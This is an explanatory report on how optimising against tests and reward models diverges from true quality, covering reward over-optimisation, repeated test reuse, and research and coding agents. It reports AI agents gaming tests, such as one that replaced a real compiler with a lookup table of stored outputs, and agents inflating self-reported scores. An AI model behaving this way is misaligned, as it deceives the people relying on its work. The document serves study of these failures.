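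The comparison does suggest holding back part of the goal as a check, just as developers hold back part of their data. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* gives the example of a machine told to put hot coffee on someone's desk within five minutes. Its owner also expects it to make no loud noise and to use the kettle in the kitchen, but leaves these expectations out of the instruction. If the machine's plan meets them anyway, the plan is less likely to exploit a loophole. The essay notes that an owner who rewrites the instruction until the plan meets the hidden expectations is in effect training on them. It also notes that a machine that has information about the check may plan to evade it.

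### How far score and property separate under pressure

The best-known measurements of this separation come from a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Companies often train language models with a "reward model", a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. To study what happens when a language model is optimised too hard for that score, the researchers used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised answers against those models, and scored the results with the gold model.

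They measured optimisation by how far the answers had moved from what the language model would originally have written. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K. When a developer generates n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the standard formula is

$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the gold score as rising at first roughly in proportion to the square root of K, then levelling off or falling. Increasing n from 10 to 1,000 raises K from about 1.4 to 5.9, which roughly doubles its square root, so even before the peak a hundredfold increase in effort only about doubles the gain. The later stage, when the gold score levels off or falls, is over-optimisation, in which further work toward a test maintains or raises the test score while the intended property stalls or gets worse.

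Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad and colleagues derived one. If people have compared M pairs of answers, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\, K\}}.$$

Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation can't add much and may do damage, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are better. The researchers tested the rule with reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a larger model to judge quality. When the comparisons contained no random errors, the predicted curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of ln M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise it by only about 40%.

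Optimising for a score doesn't always affect true quality in the same way. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare picking the highest-scoring answer to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, for this and several similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

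In two recent papers, a model's score on the measure it was trained against kept rising while a separate score fell. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model against a list of marking criteria and checked it on unfamiliar medical questions with a separate gold score. Both scores rose until about step 240 of training, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then declined while the criteria score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a model's rating from its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 over 140 steps, while its rating from an independent model fell from 803 to 502. The two ratings use different scales, so only their directions can be compared. The independent judge was also a program, so the result doesn't establish that people would have liked the later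 answers less.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a model trained on legal questions began to get worse early in training, while its reward kept rising. The model answered 42 of 84 held-out questions correctly after 15 steps, 37 after 30 and 28 after 45. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. Quality can also stay flat while the score rises. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a change to a system's written instructions that raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions made the system copy the judge's preferred vocabulary, but it was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

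Wahi also concludes that the distance a system has moved doesn't determine the harm. A one-line instruction can exploit a nearby flaw, while a large change may go in a direction where the score is accurate. Limiting K therefore restricts how far the system can search for flaws, but gives little protection against flaws already within reach.

### Resampling until the tests pass

Selecting with a test avoids some of these dangers because it doesn't teach bad systems to pass. It has a limit of its own, though, which matters to programmers who ask a language model for a piece of code again and again until one version passes their tests. Let s be the chance that an attempt passes, and a the chance that it both passes and is correct. With N independent attempts, the chance of ending up with a correct program is

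$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

In the alignment test example, a was 0.09 and s was 0.18. The chance of success is 9% with one attempt and 43% with ten, but it never exceeds a/s, which is 50%. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes without raising the chance that a passing program is correct.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming problems. They used each set's original tests to accept or reject programs, and a much larger set to check whether the accepted programs were correct. In one problem, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program wrongly turned fractions into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Several of these models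 could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, even with unlimited attempts.

The researchers also counted the harm done by wrong programs. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment. When the harm was great enough, it was best not to try. For some models the false-pass rate rose only slowly, and more attempts were worthwhile.

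The best number of attempts is small because problems differ in difficulty, which the formula ignores by giving every attempt the same chance of being right. Suppose a model solves an easy problem on half of its attempts and never writes a wrong program that passes. On a hard problem it is never right, but 5% of its programs pass anyway. After five attempts at each, it has a 97% chance of having solved the easy problem and a 23% chance of having produced a false pass on the hard one. Another 45 attempts at each raise the first figure by only three points, but raise the second to 92%.

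A later paper, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), supports the ceiling and derives a more general form of the formula above. It finds that with few attempts, results are almost the same as with perfect tests. For example, if 1% of wrong programs pass, five attempts lose at most five percentage points to false passes. Iyengar also finds that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. The rate was 1.5% for the weakest of 17 models and 31% for GPT-4o.

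This is consistent with the finding that passes from weaker models are less trustworthy, because one percentage is the share of wrong programs that pass and the other is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose every correct program passes. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is about 12%. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. The models in both studies are old, and newer ones will have different rates, but the ceiling still applies whenever some wrong programs pass.

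Checking more thoroughly helps only if the new checks make different mistakes from the old ones. Iyengar had eight AI judges assess answers to mathematics problems and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one let through slightly more wrong answers, 53% instead of 51%. On a set of science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, the same change raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points. *Verification Trap* (2026) found something similar with AI-written tests. When a programming task's description contained a false premise, increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 hardly reduced how often the wrong program won over a correct one, presumably because the extra tests rested on the same premise.

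The tests are still useful. *VerifiAgent* (2025), a paper on checking language models' reasoning, cites both the limits on resampling and work by Setlur and colleagues, who argue that methods with a checker improve more reliably with extra computing than methods without one. Some checkers, such as proof checkers, also have no false passes, so a developer can keep generating attempts until one succeeds.

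### When working toward a test improves the property

With a well-chosen test, it is often true that most of the work that raises the score also improves the system. Several of the curves above rise before they fall, and machine learning could hardly work if improving an imperfect measure never improved anything else. Theory gives some idea of when the score and the system improve together.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is true quality and ξ is the error. They ask what happens to the average quality of systems that score above a mark m as m rises. If G and ξ both follow bell curves centred on zero, then at high marks

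$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m,$$

where a is now the variance of quality, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is negative when error tends to be high where quality is low. If a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the mark adds about two-thirds of a point of quality. Quality keeps rising with the mark whenever it varies more than the error does, whatever the covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign", although the score becomes steadily less useful for ranking the systems that pass. When the error varies more, the outcome depends on the covariance. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and raising the mark makes the average passing system worse.

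If errors in test scores followed a bell curve, very large ones would be extremely rare, but errors in real tests need not follow one. For example, a useless system can score 100% if it can read the file that contains the test labels. Statisticians call errors "heavy-tailed" when huge values are rare but still much more common than under a bell curve. When errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from outstanding quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of this kind in which average quality falls to its lowest possible value as the score rises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that strong optimisation goes from useless to harmful as the error's tail gets heavier.

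A test's reliability also depends on how capable the optimiser is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a simplified model, that a sufficiently capable system pursuing an imperfect goal will cause a catastrophe unless people specify the goal in enormous detail. It also proves that some imperfect goal would still lead to better results than today's if people limited the system's capabilities enough, which it calls "Goldilocks' law". The same test may therefore work well for years and then fail when a more capable optimiser works toward it.

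Wahi gives a simple case in which optimising for the score does no harm. If a judge marks every answer too high by the same amount, the scores are wrong but the ranking is right, so choosing the highest-scoring answer always chooses the best one. Errors matter when they differ between systems and a builder can increase them more easily than quality.

The factory's draft accuracy test has such an error because it rewards calling doubtful boards sound. The repaired test removes the error by limiting missed faults separately. For a builder starting from a poor system, the easiest way to miss fewer faults is probably to detect cracks better, which benefits the factory. As the remaining cracks get harder to find, the builder has more reason to study the particular 1,000 photographs instead.

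## What repeated testing on the same data does to the result

A builder who takes the same test many times may eventually pass by luck. Suppose the factory sets a single pass mark of 950 for the 1,000 photographs in its repaired test, and a system classifies 94% of both faulty and sound boards correctly. Its expected score is 940, but scores vary from one set of photographs to another, and it reaches 950 about one time in ten. Among twenty systems of this quality that make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one passes is

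$$1-(1-0.101)^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

The separate marks for missed faults and false alarms reduce this risk but don't remove it. A system that misses 5% of faulty boards stays within the limit of 16 misses about 3.5% of the time. If twenty such systems are tested and all raise few false alarms, there is about an even chance that at least one passes.

By Bayes' rule, testing more systems doesn't make each pass weaker evidence if the mix of good and bad systems stays the same. Suppose that 10 of every 100 systems are right 97% of the time and almost always pass, while the other 90 are right 94% of the time. A system that passes then has about a 52% chance of being good, whether 100 or 1,000 systems take the test. But if a builder submits twenty systems that are each right 94% of the time, any pass is a false positive.

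The factory can correct for this kind of luck with fairly little extra testing. It can test the winner on new photographs, where a system that passed by luck has only a one-in-ten chance of passing again. Or it can allow for the number of systems in advance by dividing the risk it accepts among them. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the factory needs about 46,000 photographs to measure one system's accuracy to within one percentage point, with a 1-in-10,000 risk of error. To keep the same total risk for 32 systems, it needs 63,381, or 38% more.

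### When earlier results shape later systems

That calculation works only if nobody uses the results of one test to design the next system. But builders usually test a system, change it based on the result, and test again on the same data, which is called adaptive reuse. The builder learns a little about the photographs from each pass or fail, so later systems are no longer independent of the photographs, even if the builder never sees them.

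*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone could exploit this using only the scores. Suppose the factory's builder has a system that gets 880 of the photographs right and can only guess at the other 120, so its true accuracy is 94%. The builder makes 200 versions that differ only in their guesses on those 120, and asks for the score of each. Any version that scores above 940 has guessed more than half of the 120 correctly. The builder keeps those versions and uses their majority vote as the answer for each of the 120.

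The combined system would score about 972 on the test but still be right on only 94% of boards on the line. The best of the 200 versions alone would score about 955. Voting scores higher because it combines small amounts of information from about 100 versions.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give the general rates. If someone fixes k systems in advance and tests them on n examples, the largest error in their scores grows roughly as

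$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}},$$

but with adaptive reuse it can grow as

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

Going from 100 systems to 10,000 therefore raises the possible error by about 40% in the first case and multiplies it by ten in the second. A builder can cause some of this error unintentionally by keeping every change that raises the score and undoing every change that lowers it, which is a milder form of the same procedure.

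### Revealing less about each result

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit systems repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows their best scores.

1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point.
2. The organiser publishes a team's first score, rounded to the nearest step.
3. If a later system beats the published score by more than one step, the organiser publishes its score, again rounded.
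4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score.

If a team's first three systems score 93.2%, 93.8% and 94.4%, the team sees 93%, 93% and 94%. The versions in the voting attack mostly differ by less than a point, so nearly all would get the same reply and the builder could not tell which to keep.

With a step of one point, the published score can rise at most about 100 times, however many systems a team submits. Blum and Hardt use this limit to prove that the error in the published best score grows at most roughly as the cube root of (ln k)/n. Their guarantee covers only the best system so far, not every system submitted. This restriction matters because other researchers have shown that, under a standard assumption about hard computations, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen systems.

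Choosing a good step size in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its own. It publishes a new score only if the improvement is larger than the typical random variation in the difference between the new system and the previous best. They attacked this version and an ordinary leaderboard, each based on 4,000 labels. The ordinary leaderboard quickly became unreliable as submissions increased, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also used the Ladder to recompute the results of a real contest with 1,785 submissions, and the rankings hardly changed. That contest had little overfitting, so this mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm.

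The Ladder is less suitable for a small test like the factory's. With 1,000 photographs and 20 submissions, the proven limit on the error is around 30 percentage points even with the best choice of step, which is far too large to tell 94% from 95%. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the sample is small.

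Another method, the "reusable holdout", was developed by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues in 2015. It adds random noise to the scores so that the builder can't learn much from small differences. According to Feldman and colleagues, the worst-case error then grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of systems tested instead of the square root. Ignoring constants, the worst-case error after 10,000 noisy scores would be about the same as after 100 exact ones.

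### Counting the possible histories

A builder can learn even less from a bare pass or fail. Renggli and colleagues use this in ease.ml/ci, their tool for working out how many labelled examples a test needs. The "ci" stands for continuous integration, a practice in which programmers add their changes to a shared program at least once a day and automatic tests check each change. The tool does the same for new versions of a trained model. A test script might look like this:

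```yaml
ml:
  - script      : ./test_inspector.py
  - condition   : n > 0.8 +/- 0.05
  - reliability : 0.9999
  - mode        : fp-free
  - adaptivity  : full
  - steps       : 32
```

The letter n stands for the new model's accuracy, which must be above 0.8, and the tool has to estimate it to within 0.05. Conditions can also use o, the old model's accuracy, and d, the share of answers on which the two models differ. The reliability setting allows a 1-in-10,000 chance that the testing goes wrong at any point in the 32 steps. "Fp-free" means free of false positives, so an uncertain result counts as a fail. A model therefore has to score above 0.85 to pass.

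Renggli and colleagues distinguish between an integration team, which supplies the test data and writes the script, and a development team, which submits models. One group of people can do both jobs, but the factory and its builder are a natural example of two separate teams. The "adaptivity" setting controls what the developers learn:

- With "full", they see every pass or fail immediately.
- With "none", the tool accepts every model and emails the real result to someone else, at an address the developers can't read.
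- With "firstChange", they see the results until a model passes, and the integration team then has to supply new test data.

To calculate how much data "full" requires, Renggli and colleagues assume that the developers' next model depends only on their starting model and the results so far. The developers submit one model first, then one of two models depending on whether it passed, then one of four, and so on. After H tests there are 2^H possible histories of passes and fails. Before the first test, someone could in principle list every model that might appear in any of these histories, without knowing anything about the test data. If the test is large enough to be reliable for every model on that list, it is reliable for whichever ones the developers submit.

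The tool therefore divides the accepted risk δ among 2^H possibilities. With ε as the error that the user allows, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2^H/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{H\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where n now means the number of labelled examples. For the script above, the numerator is about 31.39 and the denominator is 0.005, so the test needs 6,279 labels. The number of histories is over four billion, but only its logarithm matters, and each extra test adds only about 139 labels. If the user wants accuracy to within 0.01, each extra test adds about 3,466 labels and the total is 156,955.

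If the developers see no results, the tool has to account for only 32 models. This is also true with "firstChange", because developers who are still using the same test data have seen only failures. The table compares these options with using new data for every test.

| What the developers see in 32 tests | Labels needed, within 0.05 | Labels needed, within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No results | 2,536 | 63,381 |
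| Results until the first pass, then new data | 2,536 per set | 63,381 per set |
| Every pass or fail | 6,279 | 156,955 |
| Every result, with new data for each test | 81,152 | About 2 million |

The second option uses up the whole test set as soon as a model passes, even if that happens on the third test. It therefore suits a condition that models rarely meet, such as a ten-point improvement.

An exact score gives far more information than a pass or fail. A score on n photographs can take n + 1 values rather than two, so the number of possible histories grows much faster. By the same argument, 32 exact scores would require about 2.3 million labels for a tolerance of 0.01, which is more than would be needed if every test used new data.

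The factory has only 1,000 photographs. At 95% confidence, the argument guarantees the accuracy of a single system to within about 4 percentage points. For twenty systems, the margin grows to 5.5 points if the builder never learns the results, and to about 9 if the builder learns whether each system passed. These are worst-case limits, and they assume that the builder gets no other information about the photographs, such as details from an inspector.

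Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month reasonable for many users, so 156,955 is too many. They reduce the number by relying on the fact that a new version usually gives mostly the same answers as the old one, and only the examples on which the two differ can affect the difference in accuracy. Comparing two models' accuracy to within one point would normally take 641,684 labels for 32 tests with full feedback. If the models differ on at most 10% of examples, about 67,000 examples are enough. The tool can find the disagreements without labels, so people need to label only about 2,200 examples for each new model, which takes about three hours at five seconds each.

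The researchers tried the tool on eight successive models from a 2019 competition to recognise emotions in text messages. The organisers had released 5,509 labelled test examples. The test checked whether each model was at least two percentage points more accurate than the last, with a tolerance of two points. If the developer received no feedback, Hoeffding's inequality alone would have required 44,268 examples, while the tool needed 4,713. With full feedback, 5,204 examples were enough for a slightly looser tolerance of 2.2 points. Every version of the test finally kept the seventh model. The developer would have preferred the eighth, but the accuracies on the test data supported the tool's choice.

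When a test set reaches its planned number of uses, the tool prompts the developers for a new one, and they can use the old one for development. *Quantitative Overfitting Management* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) extends the idea to developers who also study their models' mistakes on an open validation set. Its tool compares each model's score on that set with its score on an encrypted test set. A large difference means that the developers need new validation data. The tool also estimates how far repeated use of the test set may have moved its scores from the models' true performance.

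### Evidence from heavily reused tests

In practice, repeated testing often does much less damage than these limits allow. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled pictures that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. The team collected new test pictures from the same sources, labelled them by following the original instructions as closely as possible, and ran old and new models on them.

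Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on a new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 on a new ImageNet one. The later models lost the least, which suggests that overfitting from years of reusing the old tests did not cause the drop. If it had, the later models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. On CIFAR-10, an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best model fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its lead grew from about 10 points to 18. The models also ranked in almost the same order on the old and new tests.

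Recht and colleagues think the new pictures were slightly harder. For ImageNet, they asked people to pick out the pictures that showed a given object, and built three test sets according to how often people chose each picture. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for one set and 2.1 points higher for another, although all the pictures had correct labels. Small choices in collecting test data can evidently affect scores more than years of reuse. The results are also consistent with reuse having raised every model's score by about the same amount, since that would leave the models' ranking and the gaps between their scores unchanged.

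Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because it usually splits its test data at random, which should make the two parts equally hard. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and scores on the private part decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions. In the 34 competitions judged by accuracy, public and private scores nearly always rose together. Even among the top 10% of submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one percentage point of accuracy.

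The exceptions had unusual data. One competition had not split its data at random, another had only 90 public test examples, and a third had about 4,000 examples from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, ten times as many as the factory has. A more recent review, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), also finds that public and private scores generally move together, though with considerable variation.

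Kaggle's contestants also have a reason not to overfit, because a team that raises only its public score gains nothing when the private scores decide the prize. The factory's builder, however, can profit from overfitting if the factory pays for a pass on the same photographs it used for every earlier attempt.

One reason the damage is small may be that competing systems resemble one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of pictures, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Similar systems get lucky on the same pictures, so testing many of them gives fewer independent chances of a lucky score. If the factory's twenty 94% systems were almost identical, the chance that at least one passed would be close to 10%, not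 88%. Mania and colleagues calculate that this similarity lets researchers test about four times as many ImageNet models, chosen in advance, before the scores become unreliable.

Overfitting also takes more attempts when a test has more possible answers. Feldman and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed to overfit by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 kinds of object, so learning that one answer is wrong reveals little about which is right, whereas on a test with only "sound" and "faulty" as answers, ruling out one reveals the other. Their best deliberate attack on ImageNet used 5,000 scores and gained only about 3 percentage points. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers' habits may also limit overfitting, because people who look only at whether a new system scores well above their previous best are, in effect,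 using the Ladder.

The factory can't count on most of this protection, because its test is small and has only two possible answers, and its builder earns money by passing it. The studies of ImageNet and Kaggle show that ordinary use of a large test usually does little harm, but they don't cover a builder who searches for weaknesses in a small one.

### Research agents and their validation scores

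An AI agent can now change a training program, train a model, read its score on the validation data and decide what to try next, all on its own. It can do this far more often than a contestant on Kaggle, which limits submissions. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) points out that the agent may also change its hypotheses, code and data in response to the same score. Older automatic methods usually searched only among settings that people had listed in advance.

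*AIRA_2* (2026) identifies the resulting overfitting as one of the main obstacles for research agents. It cites experiments by Toledo and colleagues (2025) on MLE-bench, a benchmark in which agents enter past Kaggle competitions and win medals for good results. The agents chose their final entries by validation score. Choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of attempts that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points.

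*AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner, and partly to agents manipulating their self-reported scores. Programming errors can also raise validation scores. But the size of the gap overstates the damage, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck in that score, so some of the gap would remain even if the agents had not overfitted.

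*MAGNET* (2026) describes an agent that uses one set of examples to find mistakes, choose between models and decide when to stop. The paper warns that the chosen model may come to fit those examples in particular. It recommends a separate test set for the final report, but notes that this may be impossible when a company has little data.

There are also reasons to expect that the gap will often stay small. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why agents don't overfit after many attempts, and attributes this to their methods having short descriptions. The reasoning resembles the argument about histories. If a method can be described in b bits, it is one of at most 2^b methods, and a large enough test is reliable for all of them. A method that memorised the answers to thousands of validation examples would need a much longer description.

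*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the counting argument to agents that improve themselves. Its method, REUSE, shows the agent only whether each change was accepted, and divides the allowed risk of error among all possible histories of these decisions. The paper also notes that repeated testing has often done less harm than worst-case theory predicts. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* lets the agent use its validation score without limit. The study then freezes the chosen models and tests them once on data not used in the search.

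## What AI coding agents show about building to the tests

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and use the results to decide what to do next. Research agents are one kind. Coding agents now do much of the work of building software, including the programs that train other models. Developers often tell these agents to keep going until the tests pass, so the agents put a lot of effort into passing whatever tests they have. Researchers can also run the same task thousands of times and change one sentence of the instructions, which nobody could do with human contractors.

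Most of these studies test ordinary software, not trained models. People can read code, so a table of stored answers is easier to find there than among a model's numerical settings. But *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents now write more code than any developer can review, which leaves automatic tests as the only check. Someone who buys 50,000 lines of unread code relies on those tests much as the factory does for its image classifier, which it can't read at all.

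### Visible and held-out tests for the same program

SpecBench, from May 2026, is a set of 30 programming tasks. The smallest, a program that reads the common data format JSON, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, an unfinished program to start from, and visible tests that it can run any number of times. The researchers then run a second, hidden set of tests on the result.

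Each visible test covers one feature, while the held-out tests combine several. In the database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups the rows of a table. A held-out test joins two tables and then groups the result. The specification tells the agent that people will use the features together, and each task comes with a reference program that passes both sets, so the held-out tests are possible to pass. The "reward hacking gap" is the difference between the two pass rates:

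$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

One agent's database passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points.

Zhao and colleagues tested coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an open-source agent that used several other models, in about 2,000 runs. The agents passed nearly every visible test suite, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. Passing the visible tests therefore gave almost no information about whether the features worked together.

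Larger tasks had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28), or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test but failed all the held-out ones. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

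The researchers attribute this to the number of possible interactions between features, which grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The benchmark's design probably adds to the effect, because its visible tests cover larger programs much more thinly. Tasks over 25,000 lines have 54 visible tests on average, compared with 53 for tasks under 10,000 lines, although the programs are about nine times as long.

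One agent's answer to the C compiler task is the clearest case of special-casing in the study. The compiler had to work for any C program. The agent instead ran each visible test program through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the program it received in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

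Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that controlled the run compared candidates by their scores on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

Longer searches did not close the gap, and in several settings it grew in the later steps, especially among the worst runs. In earlier experiments also included in the paper, agents tried to speed up GPU programs used in training models. The visible score measured the speed of the program by itself, and the hidden score measured the speed of a whole training run that used it. The share of tasks that improved on the visible score but not the hidden one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

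The gap between the visible and held-out scores can grow while the program improves. If the visible score rises from 60% to 95% and the held-out score rises from 50% to 65%, the gap triples from 10 to 30 percentage points. It is over-optimisation only if the held-out score stalls or falls, as it did when the table replaced the real compiler.

### Does a gap mean that the agent cheated?

Zhao and colleagues correctly reason that a program which meets the specification passes both sets of tests. They infer from this that any gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy", but a gap shows only that the program falls short of the specification. An agent that tried to meet the specification and failed will leave a gap too.

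Suppose each feature of a program works 97% of the time, independently of the others, and a held-out test fails if any feature it uses fails. A test that combines five features will then succeed about

$$0.97^5 \approx 86\%$$

of the time, which produces a gap of 11 points without any attempt to exploit the tests. With ten features, the gap is 23 points. Simple compounding can't explain the median gap of 55 points on the compiler task, but there are other innocent explanations. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each feature, so the code that grouped rows could not find the columns that a join had added. The paper itself says that this failure, the most common kind, is not deliberate, and that deliberate exploits were rare.

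Unfinished work also explains other results in the paper at least as well as cheating does. Weaker models had larger gaps, which the researchers interpreted as more reward hacking, but the same pattern would appear if those models were just less skilled at programming. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently do that work once it had a test for it. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others, probably because the work was too hard.

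The GPU experiments have a similar problem. If a program takes 2% of a training run's time, making it twice as fast shortens the run by only 1%, and ordinary variation between runs could hide that. The researchers would still count the result as reward hacking if they measured no improvement in the whole run.

SpecBench also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for a different project. The compiler's developers had used a suite of more than 900 C programs from GCC instead of SpecBench's visible tests, so the model could not have been gaming those tests. The compiler still passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that gives three numbers to a function that takes two. The gap is real, but it comes from a requirement that the GCC suite left out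 because it contained only valid programs.

A gap of zero can also mean that a program does not work at all, as it did for some programs on the compiler task.

The researchers' wording is still defensible, because reward hacking in the broad sense doesn't require intent. A database that passes every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones has scored well without doing the intended task. A customer who relied on the visible tests has the same useless database whether the agent exploited the tests or left the work unfinished. The cause does matter for predicting how more capable agents will behave, since they should leave less work unfinished but may be better at finding exploits.

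Researchers can count deliberate cheating by looking for it directly. *EvilGenie* (2025) used held-out tests, a language model that read the agent's work, and a check for changes to the test files. The language model was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and the held-out tests added little. This suggests using held-out tests to check whether a program works and another method to find out why it fails.

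### What the people who maintain the code accept

Code can pass its tests without any cheating and still not be what people wanted. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of maintainers, the people who look after the software. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's open-source projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. They decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

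Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, merge rates were about 35 points below test-pass rates before the adjustment and about 24 points below after it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

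Some rejected patches did not fix the fault, and others broke something else. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests do not cover conventions, and an agent that had only the description of the fault might not have known them. SWE-bench Verified also has tests that reject correct repairs, but METR found only one such case when maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems.

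METR warned against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. METR thought that better instructions might solve many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the typical human repair in the sample changed only about 17 lines. METR also found that merge rates improved by about 10 points a year less than test-pass rates, but the evidence was weak. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

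More recent agents can also write code that works but isn't secure. Compagna (2026), of Endor Labs, tested GPT-6 Astra on realistic programming tasks in September 2026. The model passed the functional tests on 82.1% of tasks but the security tests on only 34.1%. The company flagged 16 possible cases of cheating and cleared all of them after review. Endor Labs sells security products, so it has an interest in finding insecure code, but it also reported that both figures had risen since GPT-5.6 Sol, from 67.6% and 20.1%.

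### How often agents cheat

In 2025 Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems whose tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions can't pass these tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat, and nobody has to judge their intent. However, the benchmark only covers what agents do when following the instructions is certain to fail the tests.

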